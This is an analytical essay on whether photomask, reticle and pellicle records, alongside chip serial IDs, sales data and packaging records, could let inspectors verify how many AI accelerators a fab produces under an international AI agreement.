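# Photomask, reticle and pellicle records as evidence of AI chip production

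## What photomasks, reticles and pellicles are

A photomask is a flat plate, usually of quartz glass, that carries the pattern for one layer of a computer chip. A chip factory, or fab, shines light through the plate or bounces light off it, and lenses or mirrors project a shrunken image of the pattern onto a silicon disc called a wafer. "Mask" and "reticle" mean the same thing today. According to WikiChip, an online chip reference, a mask once covered a whole wafer in a single exposure, while a reticle covered a small part of it and the machine repeated the exposure across the rest. Nearly every plate in a modern fab is a reticle in that older sense.

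Each chip design needs its own masks, which are among the few objects in a fab that are specific to one product. A fab's records of the masks it ordered, how often it used them and when it cleaned or replaced them might therefore show which chips it made, and how many. Governments could come to care about this because of AI accelerators, the processors (such as Nvidia's H100) that companies use to train and run large AI models. If countries ever agreed to declare or cap their output of accelerators, inspectors would need evidence from inside the fabs to check the declarations.

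### From design file to wafer

When a company finishes a chip design, it releases the data for mask making, a step called tape-out. A mask maker converts the data into instructions for a writing machine. Photronics, a large American mask maker, describes the remaining steps in its *Form 10-K*, or annual report, for fiscal 2025. The machine writes the pattern onto a blank, which is a coated glass plate. Workers develop and etch the plate, inspect it against the customer's data, repair any defects, clean it, and ship it after a final inspection. Customers sometimes want the first several masks within 24 hours of sending the data, and much of Photronics' work ships within three weeks.

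The pattern on the plate is an enlarged and deliberately distorted version of the designer's drawing. Light diffracts at the edges of very small features and would print them blurred or misshapen, so mask makers alter the pattern in advance to compensate. *Mask technology*, a chapter of the online textbook Semiconductor Technology from A to Z, describes the most thorough version of this correction, in which a computer starts from the desired result on the wafer and works backwards to the mask. The resulting curved shapes do not resemble the original drawing. Computing them takes far longer than writing the mask, which takes a few hours on a machine with several hundred thousand parallel electron beams. To match a finished mask to a chip design, an inspector would need the corrected file or software to simulate what the mask prints.

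At the fab, the mask goes into a scanner, the lithography machine that projects its image onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. The scanner prints one rectangle, called the exposure field, then shifts the wafer and prints the next until the wafer is covered. Other machines then develop the resist, etch or treat the silicon it leaves bare, and strip the remaining resist. The wafer then returns to be printed with a different mask for the next layer. A mask's exposure count is the number of times it has printed a field, and most of the hope of estimating chip output from masks depends on that count.

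Standard scanners shrink the image to a quarter of its size in each direction, so a line 80 nanometres wide on the mask prints 20 nanometres wide on the wafer (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The machine that writes the mask can therefore work at a coarser scale, and small errors on the mask shrink too.

Advanced fabs use two kinds of light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV), mostly at a wavelength of 193 nanometres, passes through the mask. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV), at 13.5 nanometres, cannot, because every material absorbs it. An EUV mask is therefore a mirror, made of about forty pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers with a patterned absorber on top, and it reflects about 70 percent of the light. According to *Mask technology*, EUV has been in volume production since 2019 and prints the critical layers of all leading processors and memory chips, but 193-nanometre scanners still print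 most layers in a modern device because they are faster and much cheaper per exposure. A current accelerator therefore requires both kinds of mask, and traces that use leaves on one kind may not appear on the other.

### Why one chip needs dozens of masks

A chip is built in layers, with transistors at the bottom, contacts above them and many levels of wiring above those. Every layer needs at least one mask. If a layer's lines are too close together to print in a single exposure, the fab splits the pattern across two or more masks and prints them one after another. All the masks a design needs make up its mask set.

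The number of masks in a set depends on the manufacturing process. Manufacturers label each process with a "node" such as 16 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means a newer generation, but the number no longer measures anything in particular. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Photomask Shortages Grow at Mature Nodes*, the lithography specialist Chris Mack estimates about 25 masks for 180 nm, 50 for 32 nm and 75 for 16 nm. Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*, with data from ten mask makers for 2016 and 2017, found a similar increase, with an average of 25 masks per set at 130 nm and above, 65 between 11 and 16 nm, and 76 between 7 and 11 nm. Tom's Hardware's *New chip crunch looming* gives around 30 for older processes and 70 to 80 for the most advanced.

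These are averages over all sorts of chips. Nvidia provides a better number for accelerators, saying that the H100 takes 89 masks, and Tom's Hardware adds that some designs exceed 100. The H100 dates from 2022, so 89 is a fair guide to the size of an accelerator's mask set, though the number varies by design. Published counts also differ for similar processes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Tackles Chipmaking Process, Claims 40X Speed Up with cuLitho* gives Intel's figure for its 14 nm chips as "50+", well below Mack's 75 for a process with nearly the same label.

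The number of masks in a set need not keep rising, because fabs bring in EUV where one EUV exposure can replace two or more DUV exposures, and each replacement removes masks from the set. The share of EUV masks is growing, however. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports 20 EUV mask layers in Samsung's 3 nm process, a number in the high twenties at 2 nm, and more than 30 expected at 1.4 nm.

A fab that makes a chip in volume will often order several copies of the mask for a layer, so that several scanners can print the layer at once or a fresh plate can replace a worn one. Even so, the number of masks it buys tracks its output very loosely, because a single mask exposes many thousands of wafers. Photronics warns its investors that demand for masks depends mainly on design activity, and that higher chip sales do not necessarily bring higher mask sales. An order for a full set is good evidence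 that someone intends to produce a particular design, but the same order could precede one thousand wafers or twenty thousand. Any estimate of quantity has to come from how much the fab used the masks, as shown by its logs or by physical signs of use on the plates.

### How many chips one exposure prints

Current standard scanners, both DUV and EUV, have a maximum exposure field of 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. A die is a single piece of patterned silicon cut from the wafer, and the largest AI dies nearly fill that field. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured* gives Nvidia's figure of 814 square millimetres for the H100, or 95 percent of the maximum. The dies in Nvidia's two earlier data-centre generations, the V100 and A100, measured 815 and 828 square millimetres.

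Only one die the size of an H100's fits on a mask. A phone processor of around 100 square millimetres fits six or eight times, depending on its shape, so the mask maker writes the same die side by side across the plate and the scanner prints them all in one exposure. A thousand exposures therefore print one layer of a thousand H100 dies, or of six or eight thousand phone dies. Converting exposure counts into chips requires knowing the mask's layout, then allowing for defective dies, dies lost where a field hangs over the wafer's edge, and rework, when a fab strips a badly printed resist and prints the layer again.

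Not every accelerator uses dies at the size limit. G. Dan Hutcheson of the analysis firm TechInsights writes in *The Nvidia versus AMD AI Chiplet Battle* (2025) that Nvidia still does because it optimises for performance, whereas AMD follows a cost strategy. Packaging several smaller dies together costs less, and a mask for such dies can hold more than one, as a phone chip's mask does.

The newest scanners, high-NA EUV machines, resolve finer detail but shrink the image by different amounts along the two axes, so they print only half the usual field, 26 by 16.5 millimetres or 429 square millimetres. A die the size of the H100 does not fit, so a designer would have to join two exposures across the middle of the die or switch to smaller dies. *Mask technology* dates the first production layers from these machines to July 2026 and forecasts wide adoption in 2027 and 2028, so for now the full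 field is still standard.

### Pellicles, haze and requalification

A speck of dust on a mask can spoil every field that the mask prints. To prevent this, mask makers mount a pellicle over the pattern, a thin transparent membrane stretched on a frame a few millimetres above the plate. Dust settles on the membrane instead, too far out of focus to print. Grenon, Peters and Bhattacharyya (2000), in *Tracking down causes of DUV sub-pellicle defects*, call the pellicle perhaps one of the most significant inventions of the semiconductor industry, because it let fabs go on using the same mask without stopping to clean and reinspect it. (For EUV the membrane is much harder to make, since the light has to cross it twice and almost everything absorbs that light.)

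But a pellicle also traps whatever is underneath it. Grenon and colleagues describe a case at Dominion Semiconductor, a memory chip maker in Virginia that was printing with 248-nanometre DUV light. About six months after the fab introduced a new product, its monthly mask inspections began to find small defects on several masks at once, always under the pellicle. The defects were less than a micrometre across when first seen, but over time they multiplied and grew into branched deposits of 50 to 100 micrometres. On one mask, the inspection machine counted nearly 3,500 of them in a small portion of the plate. The deposits blocked enough light that every one measured would have ruined a die in the finest lithography.

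Engineers call such growths haze. They form when repeated exposure to ultraviolet light makes trace chemicals on and around the mask react. At Dominion, these chemicals probably came from the pellicle's glue and frame and from the cleaning process. The fab responded by inspecting more often, and Grenon and colleagues recommended that everyone using DUV check production masks routinely. The industry calls this check requalification, a periodic inspection to decide whether a mask can stay in use or must be cleaned or replaced.

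Haze matters here because it grows with use. Each of Dominion's masks could receive more than a million exposures a month. A modern 300-millimetre wafer has the area of about 82 full fields, so a million exposures today would mean about 12,000 wafers. If haze built up at a steady rate, its extent could be used to estimate the number of exposures. The Dominion case gives some reason to doubt this, since the chemistry, according to the paper, might differ from one pellicle or mask manufacturer to another.

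### Who makes masks

Some chip manufacturers run their own mask shops, which the industry calls captive. Others buy from merchant mask makers such as Photronics, which has eleven factories in Asia, the United States and Europe and sold to about 636 customers in fiscal 2025. Its listed competitors include Dai Nippon Printing, Hoya, Tekscend, Taiwan Mask Corporation and the Shenzhen firms Newway and Qingyi. Customers hand over their circuit designs in confidence, and most use more than one supplier.

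SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, reports in *Renaissance in the Photomask Market* (2019) that captive shops held 64 percent of the market in 2018. It attributes their rise to the cost of equipment for the most advanced masks, which few merchants could afford. Photronics reports that work has since been moving back towards merchants, but gives no percentage. Accelerators need these advanced masks, so their masks may well come from a captive shop, in which case the company under inspection would also hold the order book.

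### The precedent in nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. In *Nuclear Archaeology*, Fetter (1993) gave that name to the work of documenting past nuclear weapons activities, especially the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. He wrote that "All records can be falsified" and that a group that knew a reactor well could invent a consistent operating history for it, so he looked for physical evidence. The neutrons that make plutonium in a reactor also strike the graphite of its core, where they turn traces of calcium and nickel into radioactive isotopes that last for tens of thousands of years. The amount of those isotopes depends on the total number of neutrons that passed through the graphite. Fetter judged that inspectors could estimate a reactor's lifetime plutonium output to within about 10 percent by sampling the core at several dozen points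 and combining the measurements with a model of the reactor.

As he himself pointed out, the method can't show whether a reactor also used its neutrons to make tritium, another weapons material, because the graphite looks the same either way. Inspectors can only check that the declared amounts of both materials are consistent with the total.

A tracer is any record or physical trace that links production activity to a particular product, and the nuclear case suggests three things to ask of one:

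1. Does it identify the product?
2. Does it count output?
3. Does it resist falsification?

Reactor graphite works well for counting how much was produced, but less well for identifying what was produced. It is hard to fake because it is a permanent part of the core and the isotopes are spread all through it. A mask's pattern belongs to one particular design, so the doubts seem to concern how often the fab used the mask and whether anyone else could check.

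## The case that mask records can show which chip a scanner printed, and how many

Nobody seems to have published a plan for checking AI chip production through mask records. The case for one has to draw on policy papers about how inspectors might enforce an AI agreement and engineering documents about how fabs look after their masks, two largely separate bodies of writing. The case is stronger than one might expect, mainly because a fab has its own reasons to record most of what an inspector would want to know.

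### What inspectors would want from a fab

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect violations, including sending inspectors into fabs to determine the "quantity and nature of chips produced". Inspectors who found EUV scanners would know that the plant could make the latest generation of chips. They could estimate its maximum output from the floor area or the number of lithography machines. They could also sample chips, perhaps midway through production, to check for any governance features the agreement required.

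A ceiling of this sort doesn't show how many accelerator wafers a fab actually made. Suppose a fab has 50 scanners, each of which prints 200 wafers an hour for 500 hours a month. Together they can make 5 million wafer passes a month, a pass being one trip of one wafer through one scanner. If an accelerator wafer needs 89 passes, one for each mask in the H100's set, the fab could finish at most about 56,000 such wafers a month. But it might have spent the month on phone processors, so inspectors would know only that it made between zero and 56,000 accelerator wafers. To narrow that range, they need to know how the scanners divided their time among designs. They could get this from a log of which mask each scanner held, and for how many wafers, because a scanner can't print a design without that design's masks.

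Some proposals depend even more on knowing which chips a fab prints, and how many. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest that inspectors could hold fabs to a maximum number of chips, or to "only manufacturing authorized chip designs". Counting machines would not show whether a design is authorised. They rate fab inspection at medium readiness, meaning it would take significant effort to make it work in practice. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic and think inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs could be in place in under a year. Resident inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits would confirm that a fab has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorised. Experts would also evaluate chip designs and compare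 a few randomly chosen chips with them. Scher and Thiergart leave the question of how to track production in detail to future work.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, goes further into how a fab might cheat. He imagines a system of chip accounting in which each state reports the existence, location, specifications and serial numbers of its most advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them. One way round it would be to declare the machines honestly and under-report what they produce. Baker suggests three checks against this, which he offers as an illustration and not as a policy recommendation:

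- instruments on the chip-making machines, or on their power supply, to measure production;
- monitoring of the fab's purchases, to find materials it did not declare;
- monitoring of the fab's gates, to catch undeclared shipments of chips.

Like scanner counts, checks on machines and purchases are poor at distinguishing AI chips from other chips. A power meter gives much the same reading whether the wafer carries accelerators or phone processors. Scher and Thiergart doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking, because making either product uses silicon, resist and gases. An instrument that also identified the mask in the scanner could tell the two products apart.

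None of the four papers includes masks in its provisions for fabs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) doesn't include them either in its comparison of eight proposals for AI agreements. It finds fab inspections in three of the proposals and chip production tracking in six, but has no category for masks. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would monitor every plant "producing or potentially producing AI chips" from fabrication onward, but leaves the methods to an annex that nobody has written yet.

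The word "potentially" would matter a lot in practice, because any fab able to print a leading phone processor could also print an accelerator. Inspectors would therefore spend much of their time in plants whose output is legitimate. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient today, production stops at any fab that inspectors cannot track. The owner of a phone-chip fab would then have a strong reason to prove what its scanners had printed, and a mask log is one of the few things that could prove it. The number of fabs is also manageable. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips.

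### The paper trail of one mask

The most detailed public account of what a fab could record about its masks is a US patent, *Method and apparatus for tracking reticle history* (Haskins and Xia, 2007), written for the chip company AMD when it still ran its own fabs. When chips came out badly, engineers had trouble telling whether the mask or the process was at fault, because data about a mask's design and data about the chips it printed were kept in separate places. The patent proposes a database that follows every mask from design to retirement.

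The records linking a mask to a chip design start at tape-out. The design file is in a binary format called GDSII, and mask makers break its complicated shapes into simpler polygons, according to the survey *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022). In Haskins and Xia's database, the entry for a mask lists the names of the design file and its top-level block, and the versions and settings of the software that corrected the pattern and split it up.

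An inspector with a list of authorised designs would start with the file used for the mask order. If whoever authorised a design had stored a cryptographic fingerprint of its file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters a single bit, the inspector could recompute the code from the mask-order file and compare the two without looking at the circuits. Designers revise chips often, and each revision would need a new fingerprint, but this is routine paperwork.

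In Haskins and Xia's account, the fab next sends the order in an industry format such as SEMI P10, with fields for the order, the mask set, the layer, the pattern and the pattern's position on the plate. The mask set identifier is probably the most useful entry in all of the records, because it ties dozens of separate plates to one product. The pattern's position is also useful, because an inspector could use it to work out how many dies each exposure prints.

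The mask maker returns the plate with a certificate of conformance that lists the plate's barcode, the site that made it, the materials, and measurements of selected features and any defects. Haskins and Xia want these measurements for quality control. Because no two plates have exactly the same small errors, the measurements could also distinguish two copies with identical patterns and show whether the plate in the fab is the one the mask maker shipped. When the mask arrives, the fab inspects it again, prints test features on a wafer, and adds the results to the file.

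Between jobs, masks sit in protective pods in a storage cabinet. A program called the manufacturing execution system assigns each lot of wafers to a machine. To print a layer, the fab has to bring together a lot, a scanner, the right mask and a recipe, which specifies the dose of light, the focus and the map of fields on the wafer.

When the scanner has finished, the manufacturing execution system sends the database a record identifying the mask, scanner and wafer and listing the recipe settings. It also sends a record whenever the fab cleans or inspects the mask. The database uses these records to keep running totals of how often the fab has used each mask since it was last cleaned, since it was last inspected and since it was new. The system can use these totals to schedule cleaning, inspection or replacement automatically.

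In this scheme, one use of a mask means one wafer, not one flash of the scanner. An inspector with the complete log could therefore count accelerator wafers directly, by listing the distinct wafer identities logged for an accelerator's mask set. An inspector with less complete evidence, such as a running total of exposures or signs of wear on the mask, would have to convert exposures into wafers.

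This is good evidence of what a fab can log but weaker evidence of what fabs do log. The patent describes a system without proving that anyone built it, and it assumes sets of 30 to 50 masks, which is what AMD needed two decades ago. Fabs are very unlikely to record less now, because haze gives them a reason to count uses and a set of 80 or 90 masks, often with copies, is difficult to manage without such records. Engineers may have no interest in the entries for individual wafers once the product has shipped, but an inspector might want to see them two years later, so an agreement would need to set a minimum period for keeping them.

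Using the fab's own log would also cost little. Baker finds that negotiators over nuclear verification came under pressure to protect commercial secrets, limit disruption to the inspected plants and hold down costs. Reading records that the fab already keeps would not interrupt production. A list of mask identifiers and use counts reveals nothing about the circuits, but it does reveal how many wafers the fab printed for each customer, which manufacturers treat as confidential. They might accept a version that gave full figures for accelerators and a single total for everything else, although inspectors would then need a way to check that the total did not include any accelerators.

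### From exposures to wafers to chips

Suppose a fab has run 10,000 wafers of an accelerator with a die about the size of the H100's, and an inspector has only the exposure counts. The figure of 82 fields per wafer, based on area alone, is only a rough guide because the fields are rectangular and the wafer is round. A grid of full-size fields centred on the wafer fits 64 whole fields inside a 3-millimetre margin. Fabs usually also print some incomplete fields around the edge, because etching and polishing are more even when the whole surface is patterned. Covering the wafer completely would take a little over 100 exposures. A reasonable middle estimate is 80, and the recipe's field map would give the actual number.

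At 80 exposures per wafer, a mask that prints each of 10,000 wafers once is exposed 800,000 times. Those wafers hold at most 640,000 complete dies, so counting each exposure as a chip would overstate output by a quarter, even before accounting for defects.

Real counts would also include rework and test wafers. The figures below assume that the fab reworks 2 percent of wafers on a given layer and runs 200 test wafers through the same mask. The last column shows what an inspector would conclude by dividing by 80 without correcting for either.

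| What the inspector counts | Exposures | Wafers inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Product wafers only | 800,000 | 10,000 |
| Product wafers and rework | 816,000 | 10,200 |
| Product wafers, rework and test wafers | 832,000 | 10,400 |
| The same work spread over three copies, but only the busiest copy | 400,000 | 5,000 |
| The same work on a layer split between two masks, with both masks added together | 1,664,000 | 20,800 |

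Rework and test wafers cause small errors, here about 4 percent together. Copies and split layers cause large errors, but better bookkeeping removes them. Copies of a mask share a set identifier and a layer, so the inspector has to add their counts together. Haskins and Xia expect that a fab will sometimes run several whole sets for one product, which makes this step more important. The two masks of a split layer carry different patterns and each prints every wafer once, so the inspector has to keep their counts separate. A few masks may also print the same wafer at two steps, where the process calls for the same pattern twice, and their counts will be double the rest. The process flow, the fab's ordered list of steps, shows which masks these are.

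For any one layer, the sum looks like this:

product wafers = (exposures of all copies ÷ exposures per wafer − test wafers) ÷ (1 + rework rate)

With 832,000 exposures, 80 exposures per wafer, 200 test wafers and 2 percent rework, the calculation gives 10,000 wafers. If the inspector wrongly assumed 5 percent rework, the result would still be close, at about 9,700. An error in exposures per wafer matters far more. Dividing by 64 when the fab printed 80 gives 13,000 wafers before correcting for test wafers and rework, so an accurate field map is more important than accurate rework statistics.

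The same calculation shows how much production a fab could hide as rework. To pass off 1,000 of the 10,000 product wafers as reprints, the fab would have to claim a rework rate of about 13 percent on the layer, and a similar rate on every other layer, whether easy or difficult. If inspectors have the wafer log, they can distinguish rework from production directly, because a reprinted wafer appears twice under the same layer with the same identity.

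The number of usable chips also depends on yield, the share of dies that work. The patent's claims extend to linking yield data to individual masks, so a fab with such a system would hold the yield alongside the exposure history. If 70 percent of the 640,000 complete dies worked, the fab would have 448,000 good ones. But mask records can't confirm the yield. A fab that reported 50 percent when the true yield was 70 percent could hide 128,000 working dies without falsifying any exposure records. Inspectors would have to check the reported yield against the fab's test results or count finished chips as they left the fab. A count of dies also doesn't show where they went. A die that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo reportedly turned up in a Huawei AI processor.

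### Why the masks of a set have to agree

A wafer is finished only after it has been exposed with every mask in the set, in the right order. The mask set for an accelerator like the H100 therefore gives an inspector 89 separate wafer counts, which should be nearly equal.

The counts won't be identical, because fabs scrap some wafers during production and later masks expose fewer of them. If the fab in the example lost 300 of its 10,000 wafers, the first mask would have about 800,000 exposures and the last about 776,000. Rework adds exposures to some masks, usually those for difficult layers. A count taken in the middle of a production run will also find the early masks well ahead of the late ones, because many wafers are unfinished. A fab that starts 5,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one has about 15,000 in production at any moment, so its first mask should have exposed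 about that many more wafers than its last, plus any that were scrapped. The unfinished wafers are in numbered carriers in the fab, so inspectors can count them to check the gap. In an honest set of records, the counts decline gradually from the first mask to the last, and someone can explain each departure from that pattern.

Suppose the fab made 10,000 accelerator wafers and wants to declare 6,000. It would have to remove 320,000 exposures from the total for each of the 89 masks, or about 28 million in all. In a log that records every wafer, that means deleting 356,000 entries. If it altered the records for only some of the masks, the counts would drop suddenly from 10,000 wafers to 6,000 between one layer and the next, and scrap or rework could not explain the difference. The fab would also have to delete the measurements taken on the 4,000 undeclared wafers and change its maintenance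 records. It cleans and inspects its masks after a certain number of uses, so with the exposures deleted it would otherwise seem to have serviced them much too often.

A record of one product is far more sensitive to cheating on that product than a record of the whole plant. The 356,000 hidden passes would take about 1,780 scanner hours at 200 wafers an hour. In the imaginary fab with 50 scanners, that is about 7 percent of one month's capacity, which could easily pass for maintenance and idle time. Hiding the same passes from the mask set's own history would remove 40 percent of its count.

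A producer with full access to the database could delete every record connected with 4,000 chosen wafers in one operation, and the remaining counts would still agree perfectly. The agreement between masks is therefore most useful when some of the evidence is beyond the producer's reach. An outside mask maker has its own copy of the order and the certificate. The plates may show wear that doesn't fit a reduced count, and somebody has to account for the physical wafers on the line.

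That last point allows a simple test, building on Wasil and colleagues' idea that inspectors might sample chips midway through production. An inspector stops a carrier at random, reads a wafer's identity and asks for its history. The log should list every mask the wafer has passed under so far, and the pattern on the wafer should match those masks. A wafer with no history is undeclared. If 40 percent of the accelerator wafers on the line were off the books and mixed in evenly with the others, the chance that ten random picks would all be properly recorded is about 0.6 percent. If only 5 percent were off the books, the inspector would need to check 59 wafers for a 95 percent chance of finding one.

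The fab could instead log its hidden wafers as phone processors. This would be hard to sustain for the largest accelerators, because anyone looking at the wafer could see that a die the size of the H100's is too big to be a phone processor. Accelerators built from smaller dies would be much easier to disguise.

A more careful cheat would run the undeclared wafers at another site, with a second full set of undeclared masks. The counts for that set would agree with one another, as the declared ones do. Nothing in the declared log would look wrong, so the inspectors would have to find the masks, the order for them or the wafers.

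## The case that other records do the job better

Even a complete and honest mask log gives only a count of wafers, whereas an agreement on AI hardware would limit or register chips. To convert wafers into a chip count, an inspector needs the yield, which mask records can't provide. A list of the finished chips, or the invoices for them, would be more direct, and writers on AI chip accounting have mostly assumed that someone has one or the other.

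### A number on every die

The most direct record would be a list of chips by serial number. Naci Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made* that such a list almost certainly exists. An industry standard from 2013 defines an electronic chip ID. During wafer test, before the dies are cut from the wafer and packaged, a machine writes this ID into each die by blowing a pattern of tiny fuses. The ID is a number that typically gives the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer.

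An inspector could read this number years later in a data centre by connecting a standard adapter to the test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package. An attacker could scramble the number by blowing more fuses, but couldn't choose a new one that way because nobody can restore a blown fuse. Choosing a new number would require stripping off each chip's package, rebuilding part of the circuit with a focused ion beam and repackaging the die. Cankaya expects that a laboratory would notice the repackaging, but he found no published work showing that one of his suggested tests, a search for traces of the acid that dissolved the package, catches tampering.

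The standard exists, and chip security firms describe how the fuses work, but Cankaya only infers that TSMC puts these or similar numbers on all its chips and has kept an archive of them. His stated confidence varies from "in all likelihood" to "most definitely". The inference is reasonable, since a fab that couldn't trace a bad die back to its wafer would struggle to fix its process. But if a chip designer hires another company to test its wafers, that company may hold part of the archive instead.

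An inspector could learn more from such an archive than from a mask log. The inspector could count wafers by their distinct numbers and, if the archive also holds the test results, count the working chips without estimating yield. For the earlier example of 10,000 wafers, the archive would list all 448,000 good dies. Each chip's number also stays with it after it leaves the fab, so the number can help trace it, which mask records can't do. Cankaya describes a scheme by the researchers Zhang and Guin in which each company in the supply chain signs the number as it hands the chip on, so that investigators could see who last had a missing chip.

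Cankaya worries most that someone will alter the archive. In December 2025, American authorities shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China with false shipping papers. A few months earlier, Taiwan had detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets about the company's 2 nm process. An insider with that kind of access might also delete the records of smuggled chips. Cankaya therefore asks TSMC to publish a cryptographic commitment to the archive as soon as possible.

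The commitment would use a hash tree. TSMC would compute a short fingerprint of every entry, join the fingerprints in pairs, compute a fingerprint of each pair, and repeat until only one was left, called the root. It would publish only the root. If anyone later changed a single digit in any entry, the root would no longer match. To prove that a particular chip was on the list, TSMC would show an inspector the chip's entry and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level of the tree, about 25 for a list of 20 million chips, and the inspector could recompute the root. Chip numbers follow a pattern, so TSMC would need to mix a random value into each entry to stop outsiders from guessing them. TSMC would publish a new root with each batch of chips without giving the batch's size, so competitors would learn nothing about its output. Cankaya thinks this would cost practically nothing, and that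 a root published now would be more credible than one published after a dispute had begun.

A commitment protects a list from later editing, but it can't show that the list was complete. If TSMC left out 50,000 chips, the root would work just as well. Cankaya calls this threat "somewhat contrived" in a footnote, because someone would have had to pressure TSMC into making secret chips before governments really wanted them, without any outsider or whistleblower noticing. That answer is fair for chips TSMC has already made, but weaker for chips made after an agreement takes effect, when a government that wanted secret chips would have a strong motive to keep them off the list. Inspectors could check the list against the numbers on chips in data centres, but only in data centres they knew about, where they would be least likely to find an unlisted chip.

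### Working back from sales

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies partly on serial numbers and partly on sales records. Within 120 days, each country would have to submit a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, including serial numbers "where available", and update it at least every 90 days. To check for omissions, authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. Foreign inspectors might see only samples. According to the draft's commentary, even a classified government project will probably have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

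Sales records are hard to falsify because at least two parties hold them. If a seller leaves out a shipment, the buyer has to leave it out too, or an auditor or tax office could find the mismatch by comparing their records. There are also few large buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power.

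Even these companies' public accounts are useful for estimating chip output. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimates Nvidia's output without any record from a fab. It takes Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it among chip models using what the company tells investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. For the H100 and H200 in 2024, it assumes an average price between $25,000 and $32,000.

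Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave figures that can be used to check Epoch's model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, called Blackwell, not counting sales to China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. That is about 8 percent too high for the H100's generation and 15 percent too low for Blackwell, but only about 2 percent too low for the two combined. An inspector with access to Nvidia's invoices wouldn't have to estimate prices and should be more accurate.

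The method works less well when a company makes chips for its own use. Amazon had not sold its Trainium2 chips individually, so Epoch had no sales revenue to divide by a price. Epoch first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of them, based mainly on what it knew about two large data centres and the share of Amazon's total they were likely to hold. Amazon then disclosed that it had about 1.4 million.

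Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's data to estimate that the largest hidden cluster could have at most roughly a million chips. They report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China, and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of these 4.5 million chips can also be traced, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

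The bound is looser than this suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten write about chips, but their total matches Epoch's figure in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power. Epoch attributes about 5 million H100-equivalents to Google, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Google's seventh-generation TPU, its own AI accelerator, counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, so the missing million could be a million H100s or about 430,000 of these TPUs.

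Epoch AI estimates each large customer's share of Nvidia's revenue from Nvidia's statements, analysts' reports and the customers' capital spending, then assigns chips in proportion, so it didn't trace the 15.7 million one by one. The missing million is the difference between two estimates, and a 5 percent error in the total would be as large as that difference. Epoch's confidence interval for Google's TPUs alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

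Finally, the total covers chips sold, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips produced. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mostly counts a chip once the vendor has booked the revenue, so its headline figures leave out unsold stock. It also doesn't estimate how many chips smugglers have taken to China. The draft treaty's commentary puts that number between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. Presumably Epoch's total includes those chips but assigns them to the wrong owners.

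Sales records are still useful, because inspectors could replace most of Epoch's estimates with actual figures if the companies cooperated. But today's public numbers are too rough to rule out a hidden stock of several hundred thousand chips.

### Packaging and memory

Someone could agree that inspectors should count chips during production but object to counting them at the lithography stage. Unlike most other chips, accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory on a shared base. Nearly all high-end accelerators use TSMC's version of this packaging, called CoWoS.

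Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90 percent of the world's HBM by value and about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10 percent of its advanced wafer capacity. Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four combined. An inspector would therefore see mostly accelerators on the packaging line, but only about one accelerator wafer in ten in the fab.

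Records of packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are probably the best argument against relying on masks, because they come from the same physical production chain and avoid the problem of telling chips apart. But an inspector can't work out the number of chips from the total memory without knowing the mix of models, since the amount of HBM in a chip varies from 80 gigabytes in the H100 to 288 in the B300, a late Blackwell model. A producer could also send bare dies to a packaging plant that inspectors didn't know about, and the count at the declared plant would show nothing wrong because those dies never reached it.

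### What a mask record could add

Mask records have the advantage of coming early. Epoch assumes that the wafers for an accelerator leave the fab about ten weeks (range 8 to 14) before the finished product is sold. If a wafer spends three months in the fab, its first exposure takes place roughly five months before the sale. That lead time would help inspectors stop production that an agreement prohibits. It matters less for counting alone, because chip identifiers also exist before packaging and sale.

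Mask records would also cover unsold chips. Epoch estimates that Nvidia was left with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a weaker chip it made for China, when the United States restricted their export. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. The H200 has roughly the same computing power as the H100, so that stock alone amounted to more than two-thirds of the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for.

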